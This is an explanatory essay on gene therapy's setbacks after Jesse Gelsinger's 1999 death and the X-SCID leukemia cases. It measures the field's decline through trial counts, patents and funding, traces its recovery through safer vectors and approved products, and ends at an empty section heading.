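# How long gene therapy took to recover after Jesse Gelsinger's death, and what that predicts for other fields

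## The death of 1999 and the leukemia cases of 2002 and 2003

Gene therapy adds, replaces, silences or edits genes in a patient's cells. Its first clinical trial began in 1990. In September 1999, an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2002 and 2003, doctors learned that two children in a French trial had developed leukemia after gene therapy for a fatal immune disorder. European regulators approved the gene therapy Glybera in 2012, and US regulators approved Luxturna in 2017 and Zolgensma in 2019.

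Two quite different things failed in gene therapy, though people often reduce the story to one death and one lost decade. In Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, recalled that the death made the field "go away, mostly, for at least a decade". Anyone who wants to use gene therapy as a precedent for other fields needs to know whether that is right, which requires knowing what failed.

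### Gene therapy before 1999

A new gene works only inside a cell. The carrier that takes it there, called a vector, is usually a virus that researchers have disabled so that it can enter cells but not multiply. Doctors can put the vector straight into the body, or they can take cells out, add the gene in a laboratory and return the cells to the patient. *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine* (Grošelj, Kavčič and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes, and each of the failures below involved a different one.

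The choice of virus also matters. An adenoviral vector, which comes from a cold virus, provokes a strong immune response, and the cell loses the new DNA over time (Saraswat, Soni and colleagues, *DNA as Therapeutics*, 2009). A retroviral vector inserts its gene into the cell's own DNA, so every descendant of that cell inherits the gene and any damage the insertion caused.

Most gene therapy trials of the 1990s were Phase I trials, the earliest stage of human testing, in which small groups get rising doses to find out what is safe. Participants should not expect to get better. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that by February 2000, more than 4,000 patients had taken part in gene transfer studies, and 89% of the 372 trials on the US government's register were Phase I.

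Expectations far exceeded the early results. In the 1990 trial, doctors treated two children with ADA deficiency, an inherited immune disorder. Their immune cell counts rose to normal, but *Gene therapy on the move* reports that both children stayed on their enzyme medicine, so it was hard to tell how much the new gene contributed. Funding and more trials followed anyway. By 1995 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and industry was probably spending more.

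In 1995 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, asked an outside panel whether the agency's money for gene therapy was well spent. The panel's chairmen, Orkin and Motulsky (1995), gave a harsh answer on December 7 in *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*. An NIH committee had approved 106 protocols and 597 people had undergone gene transfer, but nobody had definitively shown a clinical benefit in any of the protocols. Every vector had shortcomings, and scientists did not understand well enough how vectors interacted with the body. Nobody had permanently corrected a genetic disease by altering body cells, even in an animal. Many of the human experiments lacked controls or clear endpoints, so researchers could learn little from them whatever the results.

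Orkin and Motulsky also accused investigators and their sponsors of overselling results, and warned that this threatened confidence in the field. In one of their examples, researchers running cystic fibrosis trials had underestimated how strongly patients would react to adenoviral vectors, the type Gelsinger later received. The panel wanted human studies to continue and improve, with more basic work on vectors and no special funding. Brown described industry researchers' objections to the report's tone in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*.

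The report came out four years before Gelsinger died, when gene therapy had no proven benefit and no satisfactory vector. Some of the wait after 1999 would therefore have happened even if he had lived, which matters for any estimate of recovery time.

### The trial at the University of Pennsylvania

Gelsinger had a partial deficiency of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that the body needs to remove ammonia. People born without the enzyme usually die in infancy. Gelsinger had a milder form, with normal genes in some cells and defective ones in others, and he managed it with a low-protein diet and nearly 50 pills a day. In December 1998 he fell into a coma and needed a ventilator. He recovered, and by 1999 his doctors considered the disease under control.

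James Wilson, who directed the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, sponsored the trial. Its purpose was to find a safe dose of an adenoviral vector carrying a working OTC gene. The investigators first planned to treat dying newborns. They switched to adults with mild disease, partly because parents of a dying baby can hardly consent freely and partly because side effects would be hard to spot in a child who was already dying. As a result, people in fairly good health took a risk with no prospect of benefit.

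The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), the NIH body that reviewed gene transfer experiments in public, approved the plan in the same month as the Orkin-Motulsky report. The vote was 12 to 1 with four abstentions. Some members disliked the use of mildly ill adults, and some disliked infusing so much vector directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to use an ordinary vein instead. In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked them to return to infusing the liver directly, and nobody told the RAC about the change.

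The trial had six dose levels, from 2 billion to 600 billion vector particles per kilogram of body weight. On September 13, 1999, Gelsinger became the 18th participant and the second to receive the top dose. Earlier participants had run fevers and had abnormal blood tests, but none of these reactions was life-threatening. Over two hours, doctors infused about 38 trillion particles into Gelsinger through a catheter in the artery that feeds the liver. About 18 hours later, he became confused and jaundiced. His blood began to clot throughout his body, his lungs and other organs failed, and he died on September 17, 98 hours after the gene transfer.

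The autopsy and later studies pointed to a massive immune reaction to the vector. According to the NIH, as quoted by Steinbrook, the dose quickly saturated the liver receptors that take up the virus, and the excess spilled into the circulation and reached other organs, including the bone marrow. Proteins in the viral shell probably helped set off the reaction, which is why disabling the virus's ability to multiply had not protected Gelsinger. Wilson's team later suspected that an earlier natural infection had left him with antibodies that made the reaction worse.

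After investigators reviewed the trial's records, the FDA listed six kinds of violation in its *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), a letter to Wilson dated November 30. The public copy has the participants' names blacked out, but one of them, almost certainly Gelsinger, had blood ammonia of 114 micromoles per liter three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. The limit was 70, so he should not have received the vector. The protocol also required a halt if a single patient had a severe (Grade III) reaction. The FDA conceded that Wilson's team had discussed some of these reactions with it and that it had let enrollment continue, but it identified five participants whose unexplained severe reactions should have led the team to stop.

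The trial's safety reporting was also poor. On August 9, 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson told the university's review board that there had been no significant treatment-related toxicities, but by the FDA's account six participants had had severe reactions since the previous annual report. In October 1998 a monkey that received the trial's vector had developed the same kind of runaway clotting that Gelsinger later suffered, and researchers had to put down two others that had received related vectors. Nobody added this to the consent form. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the paperwork on two monkey deaths reached the FDA on October 27, 1999, more than a month after Gelsinger died.

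Wilson and his university also had a financial interest in the research. Wilson had helped found Genovo, a company that had the rights to market his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. He and his family held 30% of its equity, without voting rights, and the university held 3.2%. A university committee had examined this arrangement in 1995 and chosen to manage the conflict of interest rather than end it. The consent form mentioned the financial interest in one sentence, with no amounts. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson's share of the deal was worth about $13.5 million in stock, which later plummeted in value. Wilson has denied that money influenced any clinical decision.

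Gelsinger would probably have lived if the team had kept to the protocol, because it would have turned him away and might have stopped the trial before it reached his dose. The university maintained that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, and this claim has some support. The monkeys that fell gravely ill had received more than 15 times his dose relative to body weight, monkeys at his dose had shown only minor liver effects, and the participant who received the top dose before him survived. Even so, keeping to the protocol would not have made the vector safe for the next volunteer.

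### What regulators did about it

The investigators halted the trial at once. On January 21, 2000, the FDA suspended all eight of the institute's trials (Halim, *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*). In May the university announced that the institute would run no more human studies, and the institute closed in 2002.

New rules for everyone else came quickly. On March 7, 2000, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes both the FDA and the NIH, announced that sponsors of gene therapy trials would have to send the FDA their plans for monitoring each trial. HHS (2000) also promised inspections to check that sponsors followed the plans, and safety meetings about four times a year. In May the White House (2000) proposed fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $1 million for an institution that broke research rules.

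Researchers outside Pennsylvania had also failed to report side effects on time. After the agencies reminded researchers that they had to report serious side effects, the NIH received nearly 700 reports, some about deaths that came before Gelsinger's. Distillations puts the number at 691 people who had died or fallen ill in seven years of trials, with only 39 of the incidents reported promptly. The RAC reviewed the safety data on adenoviral vectors, which a quarter of the registered trials used, and still recommended that such research continue, with greater caution.

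Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000, alleging wrongful death, lack of informed consent and fraud, and settled within two months for an undisclosed sum. In February 2005 the university agreed to pay the government $517,496 over alleged false statements, and the Children's National Medical Center, where one of the investigators worked, agreed to pay $514,622, according to Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death*. Neither the institutions nor the investigators admitted the allegations. Wilson accepted restrictions on human research until February 2010 but kept his laboratory, where he was already working on new vectors.

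### The children in Paris and London

While American regulators were dealing with the University of Pennsylvania trial, Alain Fischer's group at the Necker hospital in Paris was producing the success gene therapy had lacked. The group was treating X-SCID, an inherited lack of working immune cells caused by a fault in *IL2RG*, a gene on the X chromosome. The gene carries the instructions for part of the receptor that immune cells use to receive growth signals. Untreated infants die of infections in their first year. A bone marrow transplant can cure them, but many have no well-matched donor.

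The trial began in 1999, and a similar one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London soon followed. The doctors took blood stem cells from a child's bone marrow and exposed them in the laboratory to a retroviral vector, made from a mouse leukemia virus, that carried a working copy of *IL2RG*. Then they returned the cells to the child. X-SCID suited this method unusually well. *Gene therapy for PIDs* notes that in rare patients the mutation had reversed itself in some cells and immunity had come back. This suggested that corrected cells outgrow faulty ones, so doctors needed to correct only a few.

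In January 2003 the FDA reported that gene therapy had shown promising results in nine of 11 French children, who could leave the hospital and live fairly normal lives. The Scientist's *More gene therapy trials halted* reported restored immunity in 10 of the 11 and said most considered the trial gene therapy's first unequivocal success.

In August 2002 one of the successfully treated children developed a condition resembling leukemia, and a second case followed within months. The cause was insertional mutagenesis, in which an inserted gene lands near a cancer-promoting gene and switches it on. The vector still carried the mouse virus's enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise the activity of nearby genes. In some cells it had landed near *LMO2*, which can drive cancer in T cells, a type of white blood cell. The enhancers turned *LMO2* on, further mutations accumulated, and the cell's descendants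 became a leukemia. Chance only partly explains where the vector landed. In June 2003 NHGRI (2003), the US government's genome research institute, reported that this kind of vector tends to insert at the beginning of genes, where it is well placed to disturb them.

Scientists had discussed this danger for years without seeing a case in a patient. Six of the 20 children treated, five in Paris and one in London, developed leukemia between two and 14 years after treatment, according to *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches in Patients With X-Linked Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease*. Many accounts, including that of Grošelj and colleagues, give only five cases. One child died of leukemia, and chemotherapy worked in the other five. A 2026 review, *IL2RG-related immunodeficiencies*, reports that 18 of the 20 are still alive, though two thirds of the patients still need regular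 antibody infusions because the treatment did not repair their B cells, which make antibodies.

Regulators had to weigh a leukemia rate of 30%, which would rule out almost any treatment, against the survival of 18 patients out of 20, a remarkable result for children with no matched donor and a disease that kills in infancy. After the first case, the FDA stopped the three American trials that most resembled the French one. On January 14, 2003, after the second, it placed a clinical hold, an order that stops a trial from starting or continuing, on every trial that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells, which added 27 trials. Pollack (2003), in *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*, called it the largest such action the field had seen, and put the 30 stopped trials at about 15% of the 200 then under way. In its announcement, reprinted in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003),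 the FDA offered to consider requests for exceptions for patients with life-threatening diseases and no alternative.

The FDA eased the hold in April, about three months after imposing it, according to a US government explainer, *What is gene therapy?* On February 28, the agency's advisers had voted 19 to 1 to let such studies proceed where patients had no acceptable alternative, according to Tufts Journal's *Gene therapy*. Accounts differ on what the advisers wanted for X-SCID trials. Tufts Journal reported that they unanimously called for keeping those trials on hold for 18 months to two years, while California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends 'Severely Restricted' Participation in Gene Therapy Trials* reported that they wanted to restrict the trials to patients who had exhausted every other treatment.

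European authorities were, if anything, less drastic. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK gene therapy report published*, Britain's advisory committee decided that it "would be unethical to withdraw its approval" of the London trial and asked that patients be recruited case by case. Germany's regulator of such treatments, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2003), kept a trial for another blood-cell disorder on hold but did not object in principle to one that used retroviruses in joint tissue.

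In March 2005, after a third French case of leukemia and the first death from it, the FDA again suspended three American SCID trials, according to California Healthline's *FDA Suspends Gene Therapy Experiments After Cancers Reported*. The danger extended beyond X-SCID, although some researchers had hoped in 2003 that it would not. *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* lists cancers and related blood disorders after similar treatment for two other immune diseases, and adds a leukemia in a patient with ADA deficiency.

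### Two different failures

Gelsinger died of an immune reaction, in a trial whose investigators had broken their own rules and whose sponsor had a financial interest in its success. Regulators can fix much of that by enforcing limits on who may enroll, reading monitoring plans and making researchers report monkey deaths, and they began to do so within six months of his death. The vector's toxicity was a scientific problem, but doctors could at least lower the dose or choose another virus.

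In the leukemia cases, regulators did not accuse Fischer's team of comparable breaches, and the FDA's head of gene therapy praised Fischer for reporting the second case promptly. Better compliance would not have prevented the cancers, because the treatment cured children by inserting a gene into their DNA, and those same insertions caused the leukemias. A safer version needed a redesigned vector. Because a leukemia could take up to 14 years to appear, doctors would have to follow the children who received the new version for that long to be sure it was safer.

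## How far the field shrank between 2000 and 2008

In September 2025, Live Science ran a *Science history* article with a headline about Gelsinger's death, which it said "stalled the field for a decade". Researchers counted gene therapy trials and patents throughout those years, and rougher funding records also exist, so we can check whether the field stalled and for how long.

### New trials

*Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) counts the new trials approved each year, using a database the team started in 1997.

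| Year | New trials |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 66 |
| 1996 | 51 |
| 1997 | 79 |
| 1998 | 64 |
| 1999 | 113 |
| 2000 | 94 |
| 2001 | 96 |
| 2002 | 76 |
| 2003 | 53 |

New trials fell by more than half between 1999 and 2003, but 1999 was an exceptional year. The four years before it averaged 65 new trials a year, and the number stayed well above that in 2000 and 2001, the first two full years after Gelsinger died. It fell below that average only in 2003, the year the FDA put retroviral trials on hold, and the shortfall was less than a fifth.

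Gelsinger's death may still have caused the decline despite the delay, because researchers had probably planned many of the trials of 2000 before he died. The delay also fits what companies said at the time. In Scrip's *Gene Therapy Trials and Tribulations*, written soon after the death, executives said that the extra scrutiny had not yet changed their trials or long-term plans. The agencies had not announced any new requirements, and few companies used adenoviral vectors anyway.

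The database's running total gives a rough answer for the years after 2003. It rose from 918 trials at the end of January 2004 to 1,843 by June 2012 (Ginn, Alexander and colleagues, 2013, *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide to 2012*). That is about 110 new entries a year, close to the 1999 peak. Some of these must have been older trials that the compilers found late, so the real average was lower. But if any of those older trials dated from 2002 or 2003, the slump was also shallower than the table suggests.

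Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, used a later version of the same database. They counted 117 new trials in 1999 and 120 in 2008. The number fell between 2009 and 2012, then reached a record 163 in 2015. By this measure, the field had passed its old peak by 2008, nine years after Gelsinger's death, and had probably come close several years earlier.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the dips to published reports of patients harmed by gene therapy. That is plausible for 2002 and 2003 but less so for 2009, when the financial crisis is at least as likely a cause. David Bodine, a gene therapy researcher at the NIH, said in Xconomy's *David M. Bodine Q&A* (2009) that the stock market had left charitable foundations with no money to spare. The number of European gene and cell therapy trials also peaked between 2007 and 2009 and then declined, according to *Clinical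 development of gene- and cell-based therapies*, although that count excludes Phase I trials and more than half of the trials in it are of cell therapies.

The totals are also a poor measure of what happened to trials for diseases caused by a single faulty gene, such as Gelsinger's or X-SCID. These were only 10% of the trials that Hanna and colleagues counted, while about 64% were for cancer. If every single-gene trial had stopped in 2000, the total would have fallen by only about a tenth, and a modest rise in cancer trials would have made up the difference. Cancer trials also had less reason to stop, since a patient with advanced cancer may reasonably accept a risk that a fairly healthy 18-year-old should not.

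Some inherited-disease research continued. The database listed 90 trials for single-gene diseases in January 2004 and 231 by the end of 2015, so the average number added per year roughly doubled after January 2004. But most of that growth could have come after 2008, following a long stall.

The number of trials also doesn't show how fast each one moved, because a database counts a slow trial the same as one that fills up in six months. Maria Grazia Roncarolo led a trial in Milan for another form of severe combined immunodeficiency, and she was allowed to enroll only one patient at a time. The first 14 patients took eight years, she told Science News in *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*.

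Few trials reached the late stages either. In January 2004, 84% of the 918 trials in the database were in Phase I or combined Phase I/II, which are small trials that mainly test safety. Starting even a hundred of these a year would not necessarily bring the field much closer to a treatment that anyone could buy. Only 15 trials were in Phase III, the large trials that usually come before approval. By the end of 2015, 86 of 2,335 were.

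### Patents and press coverage

*Progress and setbacks* (Kapoor and Klueter, 2020), the most careful attempt to measure how far the field shrank, uses patents to compare gene therapy with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made immune proteins that became a major class of drugs. It defines a setback as a technical challenge that appears only when people try to advance a technology, and that holds back or reverses its progress. By that definition, the toxic vector in Gelsinger's trial was a setback, but the broken enrollment rules were not.

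Kapoor and Klueter dated the setbacks by measuring the tone of more than 7,000 articles on the two technologies from six newspapers and magazines and three scientific journals. For each article they divided the number of negative words by the number of positive ones, leaving out words like "cancer" and "disease" that are neutral in this context, and then averaged the scores by year. Coverage of gene therapy turned sharply negative from 1999 to 2002 and then gradually improved. If press tone is a fair guide to reputation, gene therapy's reputation began to recover about three years after Gelsinger died.

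They then examined 19,412 gene therapy patent records with application dates from 1982 to 2015. Each record groups the filings for one invention, so an invention filed in ten countries counts once. They had first removed about a third of the original records, mostly those covering general genetic tools such as probes, because the Human Genome Project had produced many broad gene patents with little connection to treatment.

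A simple total would mix two things: organizations changing their behavior, and different organizations entering or leaving the field. Kapoor and Klueter therefore used a fixed-effects model, which gives every organization its own baseline and asks how far it departed from that baseline. In simplified form:

expected patents = exp(organization's baseline + *b* × post-setback + controls)

The post-setback term is 1 from 2003 to 2005 and 0 from 1998 to 2002. The controls include the organization's recent patents and its country's income per person. The estimate for *b* was −0.11, which means a typical organization applied for about 11% fewer gene therapy patents than before. The standard error was 0.06, so the real fall could have been anything from almost nothing to about 20%.

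The average hides large differences between groups. Kapoor and Klueter report the first three ratios below, and the other five follow from their published coefficients.

| Group | Patenting in 2003–2005 relative to 1998–2002 |
|---|---|
| All organizations | 0.89 |
| Countries where capital moves easily | 0.75 |
| Countries where capital moves less easily | 1.1 |
| Public research organizations | 1.15 |
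| Established drug companies | 0.77 |
| Biotechnology companies | 0.71 |
| Firms listed on a stock market | 0.70 |
| Privately financed firms | 0.94 |

The country measure is an index of investment freedom from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. The United States, Britain and Switzerland score high, while France, Japan and China score low. Investors apparently moved money out of gene therapy where they could do so easily. Universities, government laboratories and other public research organizations increased their work while companies cut back. Listed companies cut the most, and the small drop among privately financed firms was not statistically significant.

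The dot-com crash is an alternative explanation, since technology shares collapsed between 2000 and 2002. Kapoor and Klueter respond that antibody patents did not fall in the same years. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because antibody drugs were already on the market and nervous investors tend to drop unproven technologies first. A crash could therefore have hurt gene therapy and spared antibodies even if no patient had died. Leaving out 80 organizations involved in the Human Genome Project did not change the pattern, nor did leaving out American organizations.

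The 11% figure may also understate the damage. The comparison period, 1998 to 2002, includes the three years after Gelsinger's death, so the estimate would be too low if organizations had already started to cut back in 2000 or 2001. The later period ends in 2005, so the model measures how strongly organizations reacted but not how long the effect lasted.

Patents are also an indirect measure of research. Kapoor and Klueter used them because there are no good records of what each organization spent on gene therapy, and they acknowledge that the link between patents and research effort varies between organizations and over time. A company can keep its scientists but file fewer patents, or close a laboratory and still file patents on its inventions. Patents are a poor guide to whether a treatment is getting closer to patients.

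### Money and people

Kapoor and Klueter name Introgen Therapeutics and Vical among the well-known gene therapy firms that left the field or reduced their research, and say that Merck and Pfizer substantially shrank or sold off their gene therapy units. According to *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?*, large companies came to dismiss gene therapy as "always five years away, year after year", and investors did not regain interest until about 2012.

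Public funding is harder to trace. *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* (Goswami, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) describes a sharp decline in research grants but gives no figures. *Gene Therapy Today and Tomorrow* (Lundstrom, 2019) also describes decreased funding, and a significant withdrawal of support by industry. Bodine told Xconomy in 2009 that NIH funding for gene therapy had been flat for five years at about $264 million, of which only $16 million went to clinical trials.

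The $264 million is more than the roughly $200 million a year the NIH was spending in 1995, but spending may have been higher in between. Strickland, in the trade publication BioWorld, quoted Harold Varmus, who led the NIH until the end of 1999, as saying that support had risen 80% since 1995. That would put it at around $360 million, and the drop to $264 million would be a cut of about a quarter. The figures may not cover the same grants, however, so this is only weak evidence that Goswami and colleagues are right. Even if the budget had stayed flat, inflation would have reduced its value.

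Bodine said the work was taking "longer and longer", with projects stuck at a critical point while they waited for money from the NIH or foundations, but he did not think less of it was getting done. He also doubted that the private downturn of 2003 had much to do with gene therapy. He guessed that biotechnology companies in general were struggling to raise money, though Kapoor and Klueter's antibody comparison is evidence against that explanation.

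The researchers who stayed in the field remember something much worse than an 11% decline. Jude Samulski, who had helped turn adeno-associated virus (AAV) into a vector in the 1990s, told Science News that in the mid-2000s he avoided the words "gene therapy" and said he worked on "biological nanoparticles", a term he tried to trademark. Guangping Gao, who was studying AAV vectors at the University of Pennsylvania when Gelsinger died, described a "five-to-10-year dark age" in which some laboratories closed and others changed subject. Samulski credits foundations set up by parents of sick children with keeping some laboratories open.

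These memories deserve some weight, because patent counts wouldn't measure whatever makes a scientist hide the name of his own field. But Gao and Samulski worked on treatments for inherited diseases, where the damage was probably worst, and a researcher running cancer trials might remember the same years differently. Samulski also co-founded a gene therapy company, AskBio, in 2001, so starting one was still possible two years after Gelsinger's death.

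### Lost trust or immature technology

The retreat has two main explanations. One is that the death and the leukemias destroyed trust, which made regulators stricter, frightened volunteers and investors, and left promising work without support. The other is that the technology was not ready, so the field would have disappointed its backers anyway.

The patent results give the lost-trust explanation some support. Public and private researchers faced the same technical problems, but the organizations whose investors could leave most easily cut back the most. If hopeless-looking science were the only cause, universities should have cut back as well. But Kapoor and Klueter point out that academic researchers are drawn to unsolved problems, and a vector that causes leukemia is one. The same pattern could therefore have appeared if companies had correctly concluded that products were a long way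 off.

One explanation for the decline is that the technology was immature. New technologies usually pass through a slow early stage, a period of rapid growth and a mature stage, and companies rarely develop products efficiently before the technology matures. This was harder in gene therapy because it was a series of technologies. Each new kind of vector had its own strengths and faults, so researchers had to start much of their learning again. By the early 2010s, investors had put more than $4.3 billion into gene therapy companies, mostly while the vectors those companies relied on were still at the early stage. Meanwhile, research kept growing, to more than 35,000 papers and 16,000 US patents. On this account, companies spent their money on trials before the vectors were good enough and had little left when better ones arrived.

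The steady growth in papers and patents is compatible with the decline that Kapoor and Klueter found. The growth is in running totals, which can only rise, and an 11% drop in new patents for a few years would barely change the curve.

The evidence from before 1999, starting with the report by Orkin and Motulsky, is more persuasive. According to Strickland, Varmus said while still NIH director that the rapid growth in trials had already stopped, and the counts for 1995 to 1998 support this. By 2004 Edelstein and colleagues could find only one group of diseases, the severe combined immunodeficiencies, in which gene therapy had produced a lasting and meaningful benefit. New problems also kept appearing. Roberts, in *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)*, describes a promising hemophilia trial that stopped because patients' immune systems had apparently reacted to both the vector and the new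 gene.

James Wilson, who ran the trial in which Gelsinger died, also thinks the field was heading for trouble. He told Scientific American in 2009 that the death was "a precipitating event" but that "stars were lining up" for a difficult period anyway. He said researchers in the 1990s had been so taken with the simplicity of the idea that they did not realize how little they knew.

Wilson has a stake in this view, because if the fall was inevitable, his trial did less harm to the field. But he does not use it to excuse himself. He told the magazine that he would not have gone ahead with the trial had he known what he had since learned, and that he felt he had let down the university, the field and the families relying on it. He is also not fully independent of the patent research, because he had already published an article with Kapoor and Klueter that compared gene therapy with antibodies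 (Kapoor, Klueter and Wilson, 2017).

The timing is the best reason to think Wilson is largely right. Press coverage began to improve after 2002, but by most accounts investors stayed away until about 2012, when Europe approved Glybera. If they had mainly been waiting for the scandal to fade, some should have come back much sooner, so it seems more likely that they were waiting for a treatment that worked. The deaths and leukemias probably lengthened that wait, since trials like Roncarolo's had to treat patients one at a time, but nobody has measured by how much.

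## Recovery since 2008 and the deaths that came after it

Gene therapy could not recover until researchers had dealt with the immune reaction that killed Gelsinger and the misplaced insertions that gave children leukemia. They made progress on both by changing the vectors, and convincing results began to appear in 2008. Patients have died since then, so we can also check whether those deaths stopped the field.

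### Better vectors

For treatments that go directly into the body, many researchers replaced adenovirus with AAV. They considered it safer because it provokes a weaker immune response and its DNA mostly stays in the cell nucleus without joining the chromosomes (Büning, 2013, *Gene therapy enters the pharma market*). Dividing cells lose this separate DNA, so AAV works best in tissue whose cells seldom divide, such as muscle, nerve and retina.

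Lower doses don't explain the improvement, at least outside the eye. The approved dose of Glybera was 1 trillion vector copies per kilogram of body weight, and Zolgensma's is 110 trillion (Shahryari, Saghaeian Jazi and colleagues, 2019, *Development and Clinical Translation of Approved Gene Therapy Products for Genetic Disorders*). Zolgensma's dose is roughly 180 times the 600 billion per kilogram that Gelsinger received. AAV must be far milder than adenovirus for children to survive such doses, but doses this large also reduce the safety margin.

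The eye is an easier target because it is small and enclosed. Surgeons inject 0.3 milliliters of Luxturna under the retina, and little of it reaches the rest of the body.

AAV did not work for diseases like X-SCID, because blood stem cells divide constantly and lose a new gene unless it is in their chromosomes. Researchers redesigned retroviral vectors to remove the enhancers that had switched on cancer genes in the French trial. *Historical and Clinical Experiences of Gene Therapy for Solid Cancers in China* reports early benefits in X-SCID patients from one of these "self-inactivating" vectors. Other teams moved to lentiviral vectors, which come from the same family of viruses as HIV and are less likely to insert themselves at the start of a gene. These changes reduced the risk of cancer but did not eliminate it. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* (2026), an overview of the industry, links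 to reports of cancers after a treatment for a rare brain disease that used a lentiviral vector.

### The trials of 2008 and 2011

In 2008 a team in London and another in Philadelphia each reported on three patients with Leber's congenital amaurosis, an inherited form of blindness. The patients had faults in the gene *RPE65*, and surgeons had used AAV to put a working copy into one of each patient's eyes. The trials were meant to test safety, but all three Philadelphia patients and one of the London patients could see somewhat better afterwards.

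In 2011 a London-led team reported on six men with severe hemophilia B, whose blood lacks a clotting protein called factor IX. After a single infusion of AAV, all six made the protein at 2% to 11% of the normal level, and four could stop their regular factor IX injections. Two men showed signs of liver irritation, but short courses of steroids controlled it, so the trial could continue, unlike the earlier hemophilia trial.

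These trials treated only 12 people and had no control groups. The lack of controls matters less than usual for hemophilia, because a man with the severe form does not start making factor IX on his own. But vision tests depend partly on the patient's effort and expectations, so the blindness treatment still needed a controlled trial.

### The first approved products

| Product | First approval | Disease | Main evidence | Price |
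|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendicine | China, 2003 | Head and neck cancer | Trial in four Beijing hospitals | $387 per injection |
| Glybera | EU, 2012 | Lipoprotein lipase deficiency | 27 patients, no control group | About €1.1 million |
| Imlygic | US, 2015 | Melanoma | Controlled trial with 436 patients | $65,000 |
| Strimvelis | EU, 2016 | ADA deficiency | All patients alive after a median of seven years | €594,000 |
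| Luxturna | US, 2017 | Inherited blindness | 21 treated patients, 10 controls | $850,000 for both eyes |
| Zolgensma | US, 2019 | Spinal muscular atrophy | Infants compared with the usual course of the disease | From $2.1 million |

China approved Gendicine in October 2003, during the supposed stall. It uses an adenoviral vector, as Gelsinger's trial did, but doctors inject it into the tumor. Shahryari and colleagues report that patients given Gendicine responded better and lived longer than control groups, but most of the studies they describe came after the approval. China approved a second adenoviral cancer treatment, Oncorine, in 2005. The stall was therefore mainly Western, and it partly reflected how much evidence Western regulators wanted.

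That evidence was thin for Glybera, a treatment for a very rare disease in which fat builds up in the blood and can cause dangerous inflammation of the pancreas (pancreatitis). In each of its first two trials, half the patients reached the target, which in the second was a 40% fall in blood fats. But blood fats returned to their starting levels within 31 months in the first trial and 26 weeks in the second. Patients did seem to have fewer attacks of pancreatitis. The company applied for approval in December 2009. European regulators refused in June 2011, and one of their two committees refused again after re-examining the application. In January 2012 the European Commission asked them to reconsider Glybera for only the most severely affected patients, and both committees then supported approval for that group.

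Health insurers were harder to persuade. France's assessors decided that Glybera's benefit did not justify paying for it. In Germany, one insurer paid about €900,000 to treat a patient in Berlin in September 2015, but *Early Insights from Commercialization of Gene Therapies in Europe* (Touchot and Flume, 2017) reports that other German insurers did not do the same. *Viral vector platforms within the gene therapy landscape* counts only four patients who received Glybera outside trials, three of whom were charged €1 each so that the remaining stock would be used. Its maker, uniQure, let the authorization expire in October 2017 (*Two Decades of Global Progress in Authorized Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products*).

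Strimvelis had much better evidence, and Italy quickly agreed to pay for it. The therapy treats ADA deficiency, the disease that the two children in the 1990 trial had. But only about 15 patients a year in Europe need such a treatment, and by late 2016 only one hospital, in Milan, could give it.

The first gene therapy approved in the United States was Imlygic, a cancer treatment made from a modified herpes virus that multiplies in tumor cells and carries a gene that stimulates the immune system. In 2017 the FDA also approved Kymriah and Yescarta, which add a gene to a patient's own immune cells so that the cells attack blood cancers.

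That December, the FDA approved Luxturna, the first gene therapy for an inherited disease to be approved in the United States. Its controlled trial tested whether people could find their way around obstacles in different levels of light, and after a year the treated group did significantly better than the controls. Luxturna uses AAV to deliver *RPE65*, so it grew out of the same line of work as the 2008 trials.

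Zolgensma treats spinal muscular atrophy, which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles and, in its severe form, usually kills in infancy. Randomly leaving some infants untreated would have been hard to justify. High (2020) argues in *Turning genes into medicines* that the results were clear without an untreated group, because doctors knew how the disease normally progresses, and the infants who received Zolgensma reached motor milestones that untreated infants never had. More than 6,000 patients had been treated with Zolgensma by November 2026, far more than with Glybera.

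### Investors return

BioCentury's *Gene therapy's coming of age* (July 2015) reported that gene therapy had attracted almost $6 billion of investment in 18 months, more than the $4.3 billion invested in all the years up to the early 2010s. Hanna and colleagues cite a November 2015 survey that found 418 gene therapies in development, four times as many as in 2012.

High and Hanna and colleagues give Glybera's approval some of the credit. If they are right, it helped by showing that a Western regulator would approve a gene therapy, since the $6 billion arrived before anyone had bought Glybera. Most of the experts BioCentury polled thought better vectors had prepared the way. Some thought the trigger was excitement about related technologies: gene editing and the engineered immune cells that became Kymriah and Yescarta. The successes in blindness and hemophilia probably mattered too, because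 they came just before the money and used the vector that many of the new companies adopted.

Regulators also relaxed their oversight. In 2018 the NIH and the FDA ended their double review of gene therapy trials, which left the FDA in sole charge, as it is for other drugs. The NIH committee that had reviewed Gelsinger's trial stopped reviewing trials.

### Deaths since 2020

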